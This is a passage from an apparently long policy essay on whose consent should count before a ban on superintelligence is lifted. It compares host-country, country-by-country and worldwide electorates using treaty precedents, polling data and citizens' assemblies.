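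Some people in the host countries may vote with outsiders in mind. If host publics refused a reckless project, they would also protect everyone else. But host publics, like Arden's voters, would weigh the profits against the danger, and might reasonably accept a risk that outsiders would not.

In the "technological cage" argument, one of the signatories of FLI's statement supposes that developers manage to keep superintelligence under control. The country that has it will then stop others from building their own, much as the first nuclear powers used non-proliferation treaties. It may offer them some money and technology in return for cooperation, but it will use force if they refuse. Non-proliferation restricts only weapons, whereas a monopoly on superintelligence would restrict invention itself and could permanently hold back every other country's progress. Outsiders could therefore be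 harmed even if control succeeded, and they would share in the catastrophe if it failed.

The nuclear comparison is less one-sided than this suggests. Many countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they wanted their neighbours to stay without nuclear weapons, and they were promised access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty also didn't stop India, Pakistan and North Korea from testing weapons after it came into force. A superintelligence might make it impossible for countries to escape such restrictions, but the argument has to assume this because nuclear history doesn't show it.

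A better reply is that host countries serve their own interests by treating other countries generously. Forethought points out that countries facing domination might steal the AI model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or launch military strikes. It therefore recommends giving countries outside the project major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. Some sharing already happens, as when China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026).

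But a partnership on today's AI doesn't commit host countries to sharing superintelligence. The reassurances would also have to hold after the project succeeded, when by Forethought's own account nobody might be able to enforce them. The signatory cites Ukraine, which gave up its nuclear weapons in exchange for security assurances. Other countries are safer relying on what they can secure while host countries still need their cooperation. A few, such as the Netherlands, can bargain with chip-making equipment, and Forethought thinks that threats to withhold essential components could win such countries access to the AI model itself. Most countries in Africa and Latin America can't make such threats and don't host frontier developers, so their people have no influence by either route.

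### The test-ban treaty's 44 states

Diplomats have written a list of capable countries into a treaty before. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it enters into force only after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have signed and ratified it. The annex lists the countries that took part in that year's disarmament negotiations in Geneva and had nuclear power or research reactors. This criterion was deliberately broad and included Peru and Bangladesh, which had research reactors but no weapons. The annex is therefore closer to a list of countries with data centres than to a list of frontier developers. Fixed lists also go out of date, and the annex still names Zaire, which became the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1997.

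The purpose was to ensure that no nuclear power gave up testing while a rival was free to continue. India objected to a clause that made the treaty depend on its signature whether or not it wanted to join, and blocked agreement in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

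Thirty years later, 188 countries have signed the treaty and 179 have ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It is still not in force because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 did not bring entry into force any closer because Tonga is not one of the 44.

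The ban has nevertheless worked fairly well. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty, and only North Korea has carried out any this century, the last in 2017. An international organisation already runs a worldwide monitoring network. Annex 2 probably contributed little to this success, since countries have kept to the ban without the guarantee it was meant to provide. The rule also delays on-site inspections, which cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Nobody can therefore use them to settle the American accusation that Russia and China have conducted very small tests, which both deny. President Trump threatened in October 2025 to resume American testing, but had not done so by the treaty's anniversary in September 2026.

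If a treaty on superintelligence applied the Annex 2 rule to ending a ban, a single holdout would prolong the ban instead of preventing it. Supporters of a ban would therefore want an easy rule for starting it and something like Annex 2 for ending it. They should expect host countries to notice the difference and bargain over it before signing.

Annex 2 counts governments, so it is a poor guide to what publics want. Nearly half of the world's people live in the nine countries whose ratifications are missing, but North Korea, with 0.3% of them, could hold up the treaty alone. In the United States, the Senate blocked ratification in 1999, when the treaty fell well short of the necessary two thirds. Ordinary people did have influence earlier. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), from a medical movement against nuclear weapons, credits protests over the health and environmental effects of testing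 with bringing about the partial ban of 1963. Madeleine Albright, the US ambassador to the UN, called the 1996 treaty one "sought by ordinary people everywhere". Campaigners in countries without nuclear weapons could help to bring a treaty about, but they could not make the nine governments ratify it.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

In May 2026 the two main hosts, the United States and China, agreed to hold government talks on AI, Xinhua reported. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this agreement seventh.

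The White House called its AI dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese list, however, refers only to AI. A headline about a U.S.-China agreement on superintelligence may therefore have nothing to do with AI that outperforms all humans.

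Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China would keep competing but would share methods of testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on safety and human control of AI, while Trump again opposed global regulation, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The two countries' disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

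The two governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other and, by Bessent's account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not agreed to prohibit superintelligence or to set conditions for building it, so there was no ban for their publics to approve or lift. Still, the talks show that two host countries can deal with AI between themselves, without an international body or other countries taking part.

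Neither government appears to have consulted its public about the talks. The White House presented the results in a fact sheet, and such a dialogue, unlike a treaty, does not need the Senate's approval. In Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries' new relationship "has been welcomed by the people of both China and the United States", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He was describing the relationship as a whole, and cited no vote or survey. Americans who disagree can vote for different leaders, but people in China cannot, and the rest of the "international community", whose approval Xi also claimed, has no vote in either country.

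## Asking each country for its own majority

South Africa, with less than 1% of the world's people, has no frontier developer, so a vote limited to countries that host one would exclude it. In *When did the rest of us consent to AI?* (Daily Maverick, February 2026), the Johannesburg columnist Steven Boykey Sidley argued that the public has a legitimate claim to a say in how a system that shapes billions of lives is run. He wanted to put the matter to a vote but admitted that he had no idea what the question on the ballot would be.

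An every-country electorate would count South Africans as a public of their own, and their ballot paper could ask at least three different things.

- May developers build superintelligence in South Africa? Each public then decides only for its own soil.
- May developers build it anywhere? If one refusal is enough to stop everyone, each public has a veto.
- Should South Africa vote in favour when the world's states decide? Each country then casts one vote, and most countries must agree.

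A rule that requires a majority in every country gives each country a veto. The other two rules use the same national majorities but give them less power.

### Each public decides for its own soil

Any parliament can already ban development on its own territory, so this rule would change little. It suits activities whose effects stay within one country, where, in Miller's terms, the constituency matches the domain. If Brell refuses, no laboratory opens there, but its people are still exposed to whatever Arden's laboratories build.

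A worldwide halt would then depend on the most permissive country able to host a developer. Suppose ten countries have enough chips and electricity, and each is 95% likely to refuse, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that development goes ahead somewhere.

States have a right to keep some foreign dangers out. Under the Basel Convention of 1989, a company that wants to export hazardous waste needs the importing country's written consent. This rule works because someone has to bring the waste into the country, whereas a superintelligence in Arden could kill people in Brell without anyone importing it. Local consent is more useful for local matters, such as whether a town wants a data centre.

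### A veto for every public

A veto would protect Brell, but it could make a ban almost impossible to lift. Suppose the safety evidence is so good that each of the UN's 193 member countries is 95% likely to have a majority for lifting it. If they decide independently, the chance that they all agree is 0.95<sup>193</sup>, or about one in 20,000. For a 50% chance that they all agree, each country would have to be 99.6% likely to have such a majority.

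Countries would not decide independently, because people everywhere would hear about the same experiments and accidents. If each has a 95% chance of consenting, about ten of the 193 countries refuse on average, however closely their opinions are linked. With independent opinions, at least one country nearly always refuses, but correlation bunches the refusals together, so that sometimes dozens of countries refuse and sometimes none do. If the countries formed 20 independent blocs whose members always decided the same way, the chance of unanimous consent would be 36%. If all 193 always decided the same way, it would be 95%, the highest chance that correlation can produce.

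Looser forms of correlation give very different results. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the evidence reassures nearly everyone, and a 10% chance that it stays disputed and each country is as likely to refuse as to agree. If each country is 99.9% likely to agree when the evidence is reassuring, all 193 agree 74% of the time. If each is 99% likely to agree, all 193 agree only 13% of the time, although any one country's overall chance of agreeing has barely changed. So 0.005% is probably far too pessimistic, but a veto still lets a few countries decide the outcome for reasons of their own, perhaps a quarrel with a host. Such a government could also ask for payment to campaign for a yes vote.

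Surveys could produce a refusal by chance. If 55% of people in every country were in favour and pollsters interviewed a random 1,000 in each, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one survey found no majority.

Supporters of a veto could answer that it should be hard to expose people to a risk of extinction without their agreement. But this rule protects countries much more than it protects people. About 5,000 people in Tuvalu, like half of Corin in the invented world, could keep the ban in place for everyone else. Yet if 51% of people in every country favoured ending the ban, it would end over the objections of up to 4 billion people.

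### One country, one vote

The UN General Assembly gives each member state an equal vote. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, proposals on designated important issues, such as peace and security, need two thirds of member states, and other proposals need a simple majority. The table uses UN population estimates for 2023, adds countries in order of population from the smallest, and assumes all 193 vote.

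| What a group of states wants to do | States needed | Smallest share of humanity living in them |
|---|---|---|
| Carry or block a simple majority | 97 | 3.4% |
| Carry a two-thirds majority | 129 | 8.7% |
| Block a two-thirds majority | 65 | 0.9% |

If each state voted as its own majority wished, a proposal could win a simple majority of states with the support of less than 2% of humanity. The countries voting against it could hold 96% of the world's people, and only about half of the people in the remaining countries would have to agree.

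These are extreme cases, not forecasts. The 97 smallest states include Norway, Nicaragua, Israel and Libya, which seldom agree. A more realistic worry is that a host country could win over small governments with aid or trade, which might be cheaper than persuading a billion people.

The argument for giving countries equal votes rests on sovereignty. The UN Charter bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members, and its principles also include self-determination, the right of peoples to govern themselves. People in many member states remember being ruled from abroad, and Tuvalu became independent of Britain only in 1978. In a pooled world vote, Tuvaluans would be about one voter in 800,000, while India and China together would have 35% of the votes. A small nation with its own view of how much danger to accept for the sake of progress would have almost no effect on the result.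 World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Binding UNGA decisions without Charter amendment* (2017) opposes the UN General Assembly's two-thirds rule, under which 65 states with 1% of humanity can block a decision, but accepts that the rule gives small states a significant voice.

Self-determination clearly supports letting a people decide what happens on its own land. It also gives some support to a veto, since a superintelligence built abroad could permanently end a people's self-government. It gives little support to decisions by a majority of states, because 97 governments could then overrule the other 96. States also represent peoples imperfectly. Taiwan's 23 million inhabitants have no vote in the General Assembly, and the Kurds are a minority in every state that contains part of their homeland.

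The main objection to giving each country an equal vote is that it gives people unequal influence. UNPA Campaign's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?*, written in support of an elected UN parliament, calls it hardly democratic that twelve thousand Tuvaluans should have the same say as 1.3 billion Chinese. On 2023 population figures, one Tuvaluan would count for as much as 146,000 Indians. Weighting countries by population would remove this inequality, but it would also make the rule similar to a global electorate. Equal votes make sense for deciding what states must do, since each state has to enforce the rules on its own territory. But they are a poor measure of whether humanity accepts a risk of death, because people rather than states bear that risk.

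### Two precedents for risks that cross borders

Governments have already argued about consent to gene drives, which could spread from one country to another. A gene drive is a genetic change that an organism passes to more than the usual half of its offspring, so a small release can spread it through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria, either by shrinking mosquito populations or by making mosquitoes worse at carrying the parasite, but the modified mosquitoes could fly across borders.

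In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting living things, adopted a decision on such releases, reproduced in the convention's *Synthetic biology*. They called on governments to consider a release only after a scientific risk assessment and with measures to limit harm. They also wanted governments to involve indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected and, "where appropriate", to seek or obtain their free, prior and informed consent, meaning agreement given without pressure, before a project starts and with knowledge of what it involves.

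"Sought or obtained" is a large concession, because a government that asked and was refused could still say it had complied. The text also allows "approval and involvement" as an alternative to consent, and defers to national law. Legal Planet's *No restrictive language on gene drives* (2018) reports that African states had urged the parties to reject wording that resembled a moratorium. It adds that the decision doesn't mention risks to other countries. The decision therefore gave neighbouring governments no clear right to refuse.

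Nobody has yet properly tested how this would work across a border. *Regulatory and policy considerations for the implementation of gene drive-modified mosquitoes* (James, Dass and Quemada, 2023) listed movement between countries among the matters that regulators still had to resolve, and no gene-drive mosquito had reached field trials by then. Singh (2019), in *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, had already asked what researchers owe to people whom a trial may affect but whose consent nobody seeks. *Gene drives in our future* recounts how a committee of the US National Academies, trying to decide whom to consult, distinguished between communities near a release site, stakeholders with a direct interest, and wider publics who take part in democratic decisions. This distinction would be hard to apply to superintelligence, because people would be at risk however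 far they lived from the site.

Gene drive research offers some experience of seeking consent within a country. Target Malaria, a research consortium that develops gene drives, helped organise a workshop on the subject in Africa. The *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* record that participants preferred "community agreement" to free, prior and informed consent. One reason was that the project was not working in areas with recognised indigenous peoples. Participants also wanted a two-way discussion in which communities would have more influence. These reasons are sensible, but a developer was helping to choose the standard for its own work.

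Target Malaria later released a small number of modified mosquitoes without gene drives in Burkina Faso, after local communities and the biosafety and environmental authorities had approved. The project had needed local consent, but that consent did not stop the national authorities from suspending its activities in August 2025, as Think Global Health's *As malaria spreads, Africa needs data on gene-edited mosquitos* reports.

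The other precedent gives foreigners a formal role. It is the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, usually called the Espoo Convention, which governments signed in 1991. The convention covers projects such as nuclear reactors and oil refineries, and a brochure from the Commission sets out the steps. A country planning a project notifies any country that the project might seriously harm. If that country wants to take part, it receives the environmental assessment, and its authorities and public can comment. Its public must have the same opportunity to take part as the public in the country planning the project. The two governments then consult, and the country planning the project makes the final decision. It must take due account of what it has heard, but the affected country has no veto.

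Belarus, for example, built a nuclear power station at Astravets, about 50 kilometres from the Lithuanian capital, Vilnius. Lithuania complained, and in 2019 the convention's members found that Belarus had broken the rules by failing to justify its choice of site properly. Lithuania could not stop the first reactor from supplying electricity the following year, though it refused to buy the power.

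The convention has done better at making countries consult. Britain approved the Hinkley Point C nuclear station in 2013 without formally notifying its neighbours. After the convention's compliance committee criticised this in 2016, Britain asked its neighbours whether they still wanted to be notified, and construction continued.

A similar procedure for superintelligence would improve Brell's position, because Arden would have to announce a project, describe its dangers and listen to people in Brell before going ahead. But neither precedent lets a public block what another country does at home. The United States signed both conventions without ratifying either, and China belongs only to the one on biodiversity, so even requiring the main hosts to consult would take a new treaty.

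### Who speaks for a country

Burkina Faso has had an unelected military government since 2022. When that government suspended the mosquito project, it overrode communities that had agreed to it. Under all three versions of the every-country electorate, unelected governments could override their people in the same way if governments report their countries' answers.

The UNPA Campaign points out that even elected governments speak at best for the citizens who voted for them, and that opposition parties have no seat in the UN General Assembly. In about 2012, the campaign counted some 77 member states, with 48% of the world's people, where the soundness of elections was doubtful. Any current figure depends heavily on how one classifies India, which has 18% of the world's people.

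Leaving out countries without free elections would deny people a say over superintelligence because they have no say over their government. In China, this would exclude 1.4 billion people. Counting every such country as refusing would fit FLI's default, but combined with a veto it would keep the ban in place until the last dictatorship fell. Accepting the government's word is worse, because a ruler could agree to a risk on behalf of people who can't remove him, and might expect a larger share of the benefits than they would get. An independent survey is a better guide if people can answer it freely. Otherwise, it is safer to record the public's view as unknown than to count it as a yes. The government's agreement would still matter because its officials would have to enforce the treaty.

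A treaty signature is weak evidence of public consent, even in a democracy. In 2004 the governments of the European Union signed a treaty to give it a constitution. The next year, 55% of French voters and 62% of Dutch voters rejected the treaty in referendums. Governments then moved much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty, which the French and Dutch parliaments ratified without another referendum. A signature also often doesn't bind a country until it ratifies the treaty. The United States, for example, signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but has not ratified it.

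Ratification by a freely elected parliament, after a public debate, is much better evidence of a public's consent, and most people accept it for trade or arms control. It is less convincing for superintelligence because countries would ratify a ban years before anyone proposed to end it, without knowing which system a council like the one Scher and colleagues propose might later permit. Voters also couldn't undo a superintelligence by electing a government that withdrew from the treaty. A parliament could come closer to giving its public's consent by holding a separate vote on the actual project, preferably after an election in which voters knew the decision was coming.

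## Counting the world's people as one electorate

If every parliament voted on a superintelligence project, counting the results by country would give some people more weight than others. Counting the world's people as one electorate avoids this. Under that rule, a ban on superintelligence would end only when enough of humanity wanted it to.

The case for this rule rests on the all-affected principle, which led Goodin to argue for a worldwide electorate, and on everyone sharing the risk of death equally. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe do most AI development, while the long-term consequences will be global.

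A global count is also hard to manipulate. A developer can change the host-country electorate by opening a laboratory abroad, and a country can gain votes in a count of states by splitting up. If Arden divided into four republics, they would hold four of the invented world's six votes, but their people would still be 30 million out of 100 million in a global count.

Equal weights are still a moral choice. In *The Global Representativeness Index*, Hadfield and Konya (2026) measure how well surveys represent the world, starting from "one person, one unit of representativeness". They accept that a survey about AI governance might reasonably give more weight to countries with more AI capability or regulatory influence. That would make sense for predicting what governments will do, but much less sense for measuring consent, because it gives the most influence to the publics whose companies create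 the danger, while people elsewhere bear just as much of it.

### Whether the world has a public

Critics reply that a vote needs a people to cast it, and that the world has no such people. In a 2014 article, *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, Valentini distinguished four things critics might mean by a demos (Greek for "the people"). She concluded that the objection gives no reason to abandon global democracy as an ideal under any of these meanings. Even if global democracy remains a worthwhile ideal, a particular vote could still go badly, and three of the worries in this debate apply to a vote about superintelligence.

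One objection is that the world has no shared public sphere. People in Lagos and Osaka follow different news in different languages, so a worldwide result might only add together separate national moods. India is a partial answer. *SETI and Democracy* (Hatfield and Trueblood, 2020) points out that 614,684,398 people voted in India's 2019 general election, in a country where no single language reaches everyone. But India also has national parties that argue about the same issues in every language, and the world has nothing similar. A vote on one question needs less shared debate than a parliament does. It may be enough for every voter to have met the main arguments on both sides, which an information campaign could arrange, but whoever wrote the campaign would have a great deal of power over the result.

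Another worry is that small nations would become permanent minorities. That would require the same people to lose together on issue after issue, which a single vote can't show. It would also require nations to vote as blocs, and they usually don't. However, a nation that did hold a distinctive view of the danger would have no protection under a simple worldwide majority.

The third objection is that no institution could carry out the result, which would go to the governments in Washington and Beijing. This matters less while a ban is in force, because a worldwide refusal would only require the host governments to keep the ban in place. A vote can also have force without being legally binding. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union was advisory, but the government carried it out because ignoring it would have been politically ruinous. Foreigners can't vote out an American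 president, however, so the treaty would have to forbid its council from relaxing the limits until a worldwide consultation had approved. Other members could then respond with trade measures if a host went ahead anyway.

### The weight of China and India

If everyone in China and India, who make up 35% of humanity, wanted to lift the ban, less than a quarter of the remaining people would complete a majority. If 70% of them did, a more plausible figure for a popular proposal, about 39% of everyone else would be enough.

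If the world's people were counted as one electorate, the large populations of China and India would decide the outcome only when opinion there differed sharply from opinion elsewhere. In September 2025 the polling firm Nira Data asked more than 117,000 people in 101 countries whether they would support a world parliament elected by citizens. Support was 47% in India, 37% in China and 40% across all the countries, weighted by population, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Global Public Opinion on a World Parliament* (2026). Without China and India, the overall figure would have been about 39%. On AI, opinion in these two countries may well differ sharply from opinion elsewhere.

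Discounting their votes would be hard to justify even then, because living in a populous country doesn't reduce what a person stands to lose. The way China is governed does raise a real problem. If officials in Beijing ran China's count and reported a unanimous yes, support from 40% of everyone else would be enough to end the ban.

### Whether people would accept being outvoted

Host governments could more easily honour a worldwide result if their own publics thought it legitimate. Researchers have not tested this directly, but they have asked people about global institutions that would sometimes overrule their country.

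*Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries and randomly divided each national sample into groups. One group rated the bare idea of a world government, and other groups rated more specific versions. In the most specific version, the government would represent people worldwide through free and fair elections or other forms of participation. It would deal only with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, and leave everything else to national governments.

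When each country counted equally, 52% opposed the bare idea, but when the same answers were weighted by population, 58% were in favour. The fullest version had 69% support with equal weighting and 72% with population weighting. It had majority support in every country except the United States, where 55% opposed it.

These respondents had no neutral option, although they could skip the question. Nearly a third of the Americans skipped at least one of the questions on world government, compared with 2% of the whole sample. Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a world parliament, offered a neutral answer in its 2025 survey, and a third of respondents chose it.

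| | For a democratic world government on global issues (Ghassim and Pauli, 2018–2021) | For a world parliament (Democracy Without Borders, 2025) | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45% | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| China | 71% | 37% | 28% | 36% |
| India | about 80% | 47% | 31% | 22% |
| All countries surveyed, by population | 72% | 40% | 27% | 33% |

The neutral option probably explains much of the gap, but it can't explain all of it because the proposals also differ. Ghassim and Pauli left it out because they thought a neutral answer was hard to distinguish from no answer. Leaving it out is reasonable for finding out which way people lean, but it makes the survey a poor measure of buy-in, since someone may lean towards a proposal only because there is no neutral option. Democracy Without Borders sees the neutral third as open to persuasion, and concedes that some of them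 could come to oppose the idea.

Support also depends on the wording of the question. UNPA Campaign's *Surveys* compares four recent polls, in which support ranged from 40% to 62%. The 62% was for a network that would inform national parliamentarians about the UN and collect their feedback, and so could not overrule anyone.

People also seem to judge these schemes partly by what their own country would get. Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera (2022), in *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations*, found widespread support for increasing or at least maintaining the UN's authority over its members, and for giving citizens more direct representation in it. Views varied with whether a person's country would gain or lose influence. The six countries studied included the United States, China and India, according to Ghassim's summary for Democracy Without Borders. Americans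 would lose more influence than almost anyone from a worldwide vote on superintelligence, because their government can already stop several leading developers.

People may support a global vote without feeling that one is missing. In *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, Ghassim found that most people in 17 countries did not regard existing global governance as highly undemocratic.

Two experiments dealt with AI itself. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv showed pairs of invented international agreements to 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China. They randomly varied each agreement's leader, subject, means of enforcement and number of participating countries (from 40 to 160), so they could estimate how much each feature added to a proposal's appeal. Broad participation added the most. People also preferred agreements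 led by the UN to ones led by the United States or China, and they wanted some enforcement. These results are encouraging for a treaty with many members, but the participants in these agreements were governments, and an agreement among 160 governments need not give their people any say.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a similar design with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Their proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, people in China preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Across all seven countries, the preference for international rules was real but small, about a quarter as strong as the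 preference for safety. It was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in workplaces or policing, so people may care more about international control when the danger is greater.

The two countries that would have to carry out a worldwide decision are therefore the least enthusiastic about international rules for AI. China's lack of enthusiasm is more surprising, because 71% of respondents there had backed a democratic world government. Support for global government may weaken on a subject where one's own country is ahead, but the questions differed too much to be sure.

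None of these researchers asked people to imagine the rest of the world outvoting their country. A better test would be to ask Americans whether their country should hold back if most Americans wanted superintelligence and most of humanity did not. People in countries that opposed superintelligence should also be asked whether a worldwide majority should be allowed to expose them to the risk.

### A referendum or a survey

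Under protocols that the International Academy of Astronautics adopted in 1989, nobody should answer a signal from extraterrestrials until "appropriate international consultations" have taken place. This condition is as vague as "strong public buy-in", and the protocols leave the form of the consultations to a later agreement. Hatfield and Trueblood compared the options, including a global referendum and an assembly of randomly chosen citizens, and concluded that no single method would be enough.

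In a worldwide referendum, every country would open polling stations, put the same question to its adults and send its totals to a central count. India's 2019 election gives an idea of the scale, with about 900 million eligible voters and almost six weeks of polling. The Centre for Media Studies in Delhi estimated spending, much of it by parties and candidates, at roughly $8 billion, or about $9 per registered voter. At that rate, a referendum of the world's nearly 6 billion adults would cost around $50 billion. This is a crude guess, but the largest technology companies spend several times as much on data centres every year, so money is not the main obstacle.

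Governments that rig their own elections could also rig a global vote. The result also depends on who writes the question, and Hatfield and Trueblood note the common criticism that elites dominate that stage. Voters might well approve superintelligence "once scientists agree that it is safe" and reject "AI that could take control from humans", though both phrases could describe the same project.

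A weighted survey can be done mostly without governments. Pollsters interview a sample in each country, then weight each country's result by its population. Nira Data finished its 101-country survey in two weeks. The survey was online, so it could not reach people without internet access, and Nira Data adjusted its national samples only for age and gender.

The United Nations Development Programme partly avoided this problem in its Peoples' Climate Vote 2024. Working with the University of Oxford and the polling company GeoPoll, it interviewed more than 73,000 people by phone in 77 countries with 87% of the world's population. Interviewers dialled randomly selected numbers and worked in 87 languages. They reached many people who had never been to school, whom online panels nearly always miss. The 2021 edition drew 1.2 million responses in 50 countries through adverts in mobile games. The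 2024 edition had far fewer respondents but was more likely to represent the world's population, because people could not opt in by playing a game.

The Peoples' Climate Vote 2024 was a survey, not a vote, and four fifths of those interviewed wanted their country to do more about climate change. Its results represent at most the people in those 77 countries who had a phone and were willing to answer. Interviewers did not ask them to accept a decision made by everyone else. Most people also know less about superintelligence than about the weather. A survey records what people think when they are called, and someone who has never considered the question can hardly consent to anything by answering it.

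### An assembly or an online discussion

A citizens' assembly gives its members time to learn. The organisers choose them by lot, adjust the selection so that the group resembles the population, and let them question experts and debate before they reach a conclusion. Hatfield and Trueblood consider this a reasonably efficient form of consultation, but think it lacks the legitimacy of mass participation. The British public may agree. In a survey they commissioned of 2,000 UK adults, only 11% chose a citizens' assembly as the best way to decide how humanity should answer an alien message.

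The Global Assembly of 2021 tried the method on climate change with 100 members from 49 countries. Its organisers used a computer to choose points on a map at random, with densely populated places more likely to be chosen. Local organisations near each point then approached people in person and found several willing to take part. A second lottery picked the final 100 so that the group roughly matched the world's population in gender, age, education and other respects. The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, with interpreters. Organisers presented the members' declaration at that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow, where governments had no duty to respond to it.

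The assembly could fairly be called a rough miniature of humanity, but it was far too small to measure what humanity thinks. Each of its 100 members represented about 80 million people, and most countries had no member. If 55% of the world wanted to lift a ban, an assembly of 100 people drawn purely at random would still have about an 18% chance of starting without a majority for lifting it. People who refuse to give up 68 hours may also differ from those who accept, and whoever chooses the experts can influence the outcome. An assembly is better suited to drafting the question and the arguments voters should hear than to making the final decision.

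Online discussion is a cheaper compromise. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, runs a series called Global Dialogues. About 1,000 people take part in each round. They answer questions about AI, sometimes in their own words, and can say whether they agree with what others wrote. Agnew, the non-profit's research director, says a round takes place every two months with people from over 70 countries, though the seven rounds that Hadfield and Konya examined each reached about 55 to 65 countries. The organisers select participants from online panels to cover a range of backgrounds, so this is not a random sample.

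Hadfield works for the same organisation, which makes the assessment more credible, because it is not flattering. The method compares each group's share of the sample (p) with its share of the world's population (q):

Global Representativeness Index = 1 − ½ Σ |p<sub>i</sub> − q<sub>i</sub>|

A perfect match scores 1. Suppose a survey of the invented world takes 50% of its respondents from Arden, 30% from Brell and 20% from Corin, when the true shares are 30%, 60% and 10%. The differences are 20, 30 and 10 points. Half their sum is 30 points, so the survey scores 0.70. Pollsters can correct the imbalance by counting each answer from Brell twice and the others at about half, but this amplifies chance errors in the small Brell sample. A thousand answers weighted this way are only as precise as about 700 from a random sample.

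On average, Global Dialogues scored 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continents and 0.60 for countries. It scored 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age, for which an ideal sample of 1,000 could reach at most 0.79. After weighting by those combinations, a typical round was about as precise as a random sample of 189 people. Its margin of error would be about seven percentage points, compared with three for 1,000 random respondents. Rural people are so scarce in the sample that weighting by country and by urban or rural residence leaves the equivalent of only 96 people, and weighting cannot make up for groups that are missing altogether.

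Larger surveys have the opposite weakness. The World Values Survey, a long-running academic study, interviewed about 57,600 people per round on average, equivalent to about 5,700 random respondents on the same measure. But it scored only 0.20 for representativeness, because it covered about 40 countries. Global Dialogues gives a reasonable picture of what a varied group of internet users thinks about AI, and it can detect a new concern within weeks. But if a round found 53% in favour of lifting a ban, that would not show that most of humanity agreed.

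### Two proposals for deciding on advanced AI

In the Ash Center essay *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) call the present arrangement undemocratic and ask for "a democratic greenlight, not just guardrails". Guardrails are rules about how to build a technology, while a greenlight would be a prior public decision on whether to build it at all. They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can decline to pursue a technology.

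Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that invites the public's views still chooses which questions to ask and what to do with the answers, and investors' financial interests will influence both choices. If publics did decide to build superintelligence, Lazar and Pascal would want deep democratic oversight of private research and a well-funded public alternative to it. One vote would not settle everything, because many later choices, such as which data to train on, would also involve conflicts between profit and the public interest.

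The distinction is a useful test for any consultation. But they write of "democratic publics", in the plural, and never say whether one democracy may approve superintelligence while another refuses, or what should happen to people who don't live in a democracy. Their principle could therefore support any of the three electorates.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore is clearer that everybody should take part. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published by the magazine Noema in 2026, she says she would prefer in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, followed by a global one. She fears there may not be time for this, so she proposes three stages.

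- AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never be allowed to do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft statement within months, showing where regions disagree.
- People would then discuss and correct the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
- Citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible, would follow in every country. A global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, could ratify, change or replace the earlier text.

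The scale is realistic, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have around a billion monthly users, and Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week in 2025. For the second stage, Landemore points to a 2022 forum run by Meta, in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality. She wants the final document to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments that flout it damage their reputations.

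She acknowledges the weaknesses. AI models' own values are often more secular or individualist than those of the people they would be summarising, and their summaries could obscure real disagreements. The participants might not represent humanity, and users of those three chatbots certainly wouldn't, since none of the three is officially available in China. The companies collecting the answers would also be the ones that want to build superintelligence, the arrangement Lazar and Pascal warn about.

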